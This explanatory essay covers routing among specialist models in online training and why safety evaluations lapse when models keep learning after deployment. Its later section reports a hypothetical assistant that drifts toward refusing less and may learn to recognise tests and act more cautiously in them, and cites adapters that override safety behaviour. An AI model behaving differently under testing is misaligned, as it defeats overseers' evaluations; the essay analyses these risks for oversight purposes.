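When there are several specialist models, a program called a router usually decides which one handles each request. Routers are least accurate on the requests where the choice of model matters most. In *LLMRouterBench* (2026), 11.9% of the test questions had at most three candidate models that could answer them correctly, and two routers were only 24.6% and 23.2% accurate on those questions. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) reports that, averaged over 12 routers, the rate of choosing a wrong model was 5.3 to 12.1 times as high on hard questions as on easy ones. Hard questions were a minority in every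 benchmark but accounted for 53.3% to 80.7% of the performance gap between these routers and a perfect one.

*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) found that commercial routers often fail to recognise difficult requests and that many choose a model by the request's apparent topic. Even a router built to avoid these faults did no better, within the margin of error, than choosing at random between two well-chosen models. These studies concern routing among existing models, and telling a migration from an edit should be easier than guessing which of two general models will solve a problem. Requests near the boundary between categories are harder to route. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) gives the example "How does the net handle sudden increases in load?", which a router may send to a computer science expert because of its vocabulary, even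 if the question is about a fishing net.

In online training, a routing error also changes what the specialists learn. Suppose the router sends 2% of the assistant's edits to the migration specialist and 10% of the migrations to the edit specialist. If 10,000 sessions include 9,000 edits and 900 migrations, the migration specialist receives 180 edits and 810 migrations. The pipeline keeps 60% of edits but only 20% of migrations, so 108 edits and 162 migrations remain. Edits then make up 40% of the migration specialist's training data, even though the router handled 98% of them correctly. The pipeline keeps only 18 of the 90 misrouted migrations, and these have little influence on the edit specialist because it also trains on more than 5,000 edits.

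### Requests that no specialist learns from

Now suppose the router makes no mistakes and the assistant has one specialist for each region. Some sessions still span two regions, as when an engineer asks for a new table and for changes to the web page that reads from it. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 sessions combine edits and migrations in this way. The earlier figures included 400 of these as edits and 100 as migrations. To keep the training data clean, the developer trains each specialist only on sessions that belong entirely to its region.

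| Session | Number in traffic | Records that train a single model | Records that train a specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit only | 8,600 | 5,160 | 5,160 |
| Migration only | 800 | 160 | 160 |
| Edit and migration together | 500 | 260 | 0 |
| Unattended overnight run | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The single model had 260 records of combined work, but no specialist has any. Combined sessions make up 5% of traffic, five times as much as the overnight runs, and mistakes in them are easy to miss because each half can look right by itself. For example, the migration specialist may rename a column correctly while the edit specialist writes a page that uses the old name. Auditing either specialist on its own region would not reveal this mistake.

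The overnight specialist has no training data, so it remains identical to the model it started from. An overnight migration could go to this specialist or to the migration specialist, which has learned only from migrations with an engineer present. Neither has learned what to do when a migration fails and nobody is available to answer questions.

The developer can recover the combined sessions by giving them to both specialists, or by continuing to train a general model on everything and using it whenever a request doesn't clearly belong to one region. The second option gives up some of the savings but provides a baseline for checking whether specialisation helps. Neither option recovers the discarded overnight runs. To find such cases, the developer should draw the audit sample before the router divides the traffic and record which specialists, if any, later trained on each session.

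### When safety tests expire

Developers and government institutes usually test a fixed model, so the results hold until the next version. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that this approach fails when a model learns in use. Its example is an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then changes over six months. The assistant picks up knowledge of exploits from security researchers who discuss them for good reasons. Users who object to a refusal are usually legitimate, so training for user satisfaction gradually makes the assistant refuse less. It might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them.

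The argument is strongest for a model that changes with every conversation. Composer changes in steps, and Cursor tests each new version before release, so each result applies to the version that users get. But only so much testing fits into the five hours between releases. If an outside institute took three weeks to test a version, that version would be about 100 releases old by the time the institute reported its results.

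Specialised copies multiply the work of testing. If 100 organisations each had a copy that updated every five hours, the developer would release 480 versions a day. Having people grade 300 tasks per version, at ten minutes each, would take 24,000 hours of work a day. Automated tests take less human time, but with a 5% false-alarm rate they would stop 24 harmless versions a day.

A developer also learns little about one copy by testing another. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the same model trained on the same data became misaligned with one random seed and not with another. Copies that learn from different organisations are even more likely to diverge. Testing a random sample can show how common failures are overall. If 59 randomly chosen copies all pass, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all copies would fail, but a bank whose copy wasn't tested still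 learns little about that copy.

The Oxford essay proposes several remedies but doesn't fully develop any of them. One is to limit how far a model may drift from its tested state before someone must test it again. The measured drift depends on which requests the developer uses. A migration specialist might answer migration requests almost as before but answer privacy requests differently, so the developer should also measure drift on requests outside the specialist's region. Some of those should resemble the specialist's usual work, since Dubiński and colleagues found that misbehaviour can depend on that resemblance.

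Another proposal is to separate the components that learn from stable ones that hold the safety behaviour. Adapters make this separation, but the experiments on emergent misalignment show that a small adapter can override the behaviour of the underlying model. Adapters do offer a quick way to undo the training, because removing one restores exactly the model that passed the tests.

The essay also calls for detailed logs of what a model learned from deployment. For specialists, such a log could record how many sessions of each kind went into each copy's updates, and the developer could start by retesting the copies whose mix had changed most. The log for the assistant's overnight specialist would be empty because that copy is never updated. Its test results still hold for the work it was tested on, but they may not reflect its performance once users start leaving it different work.
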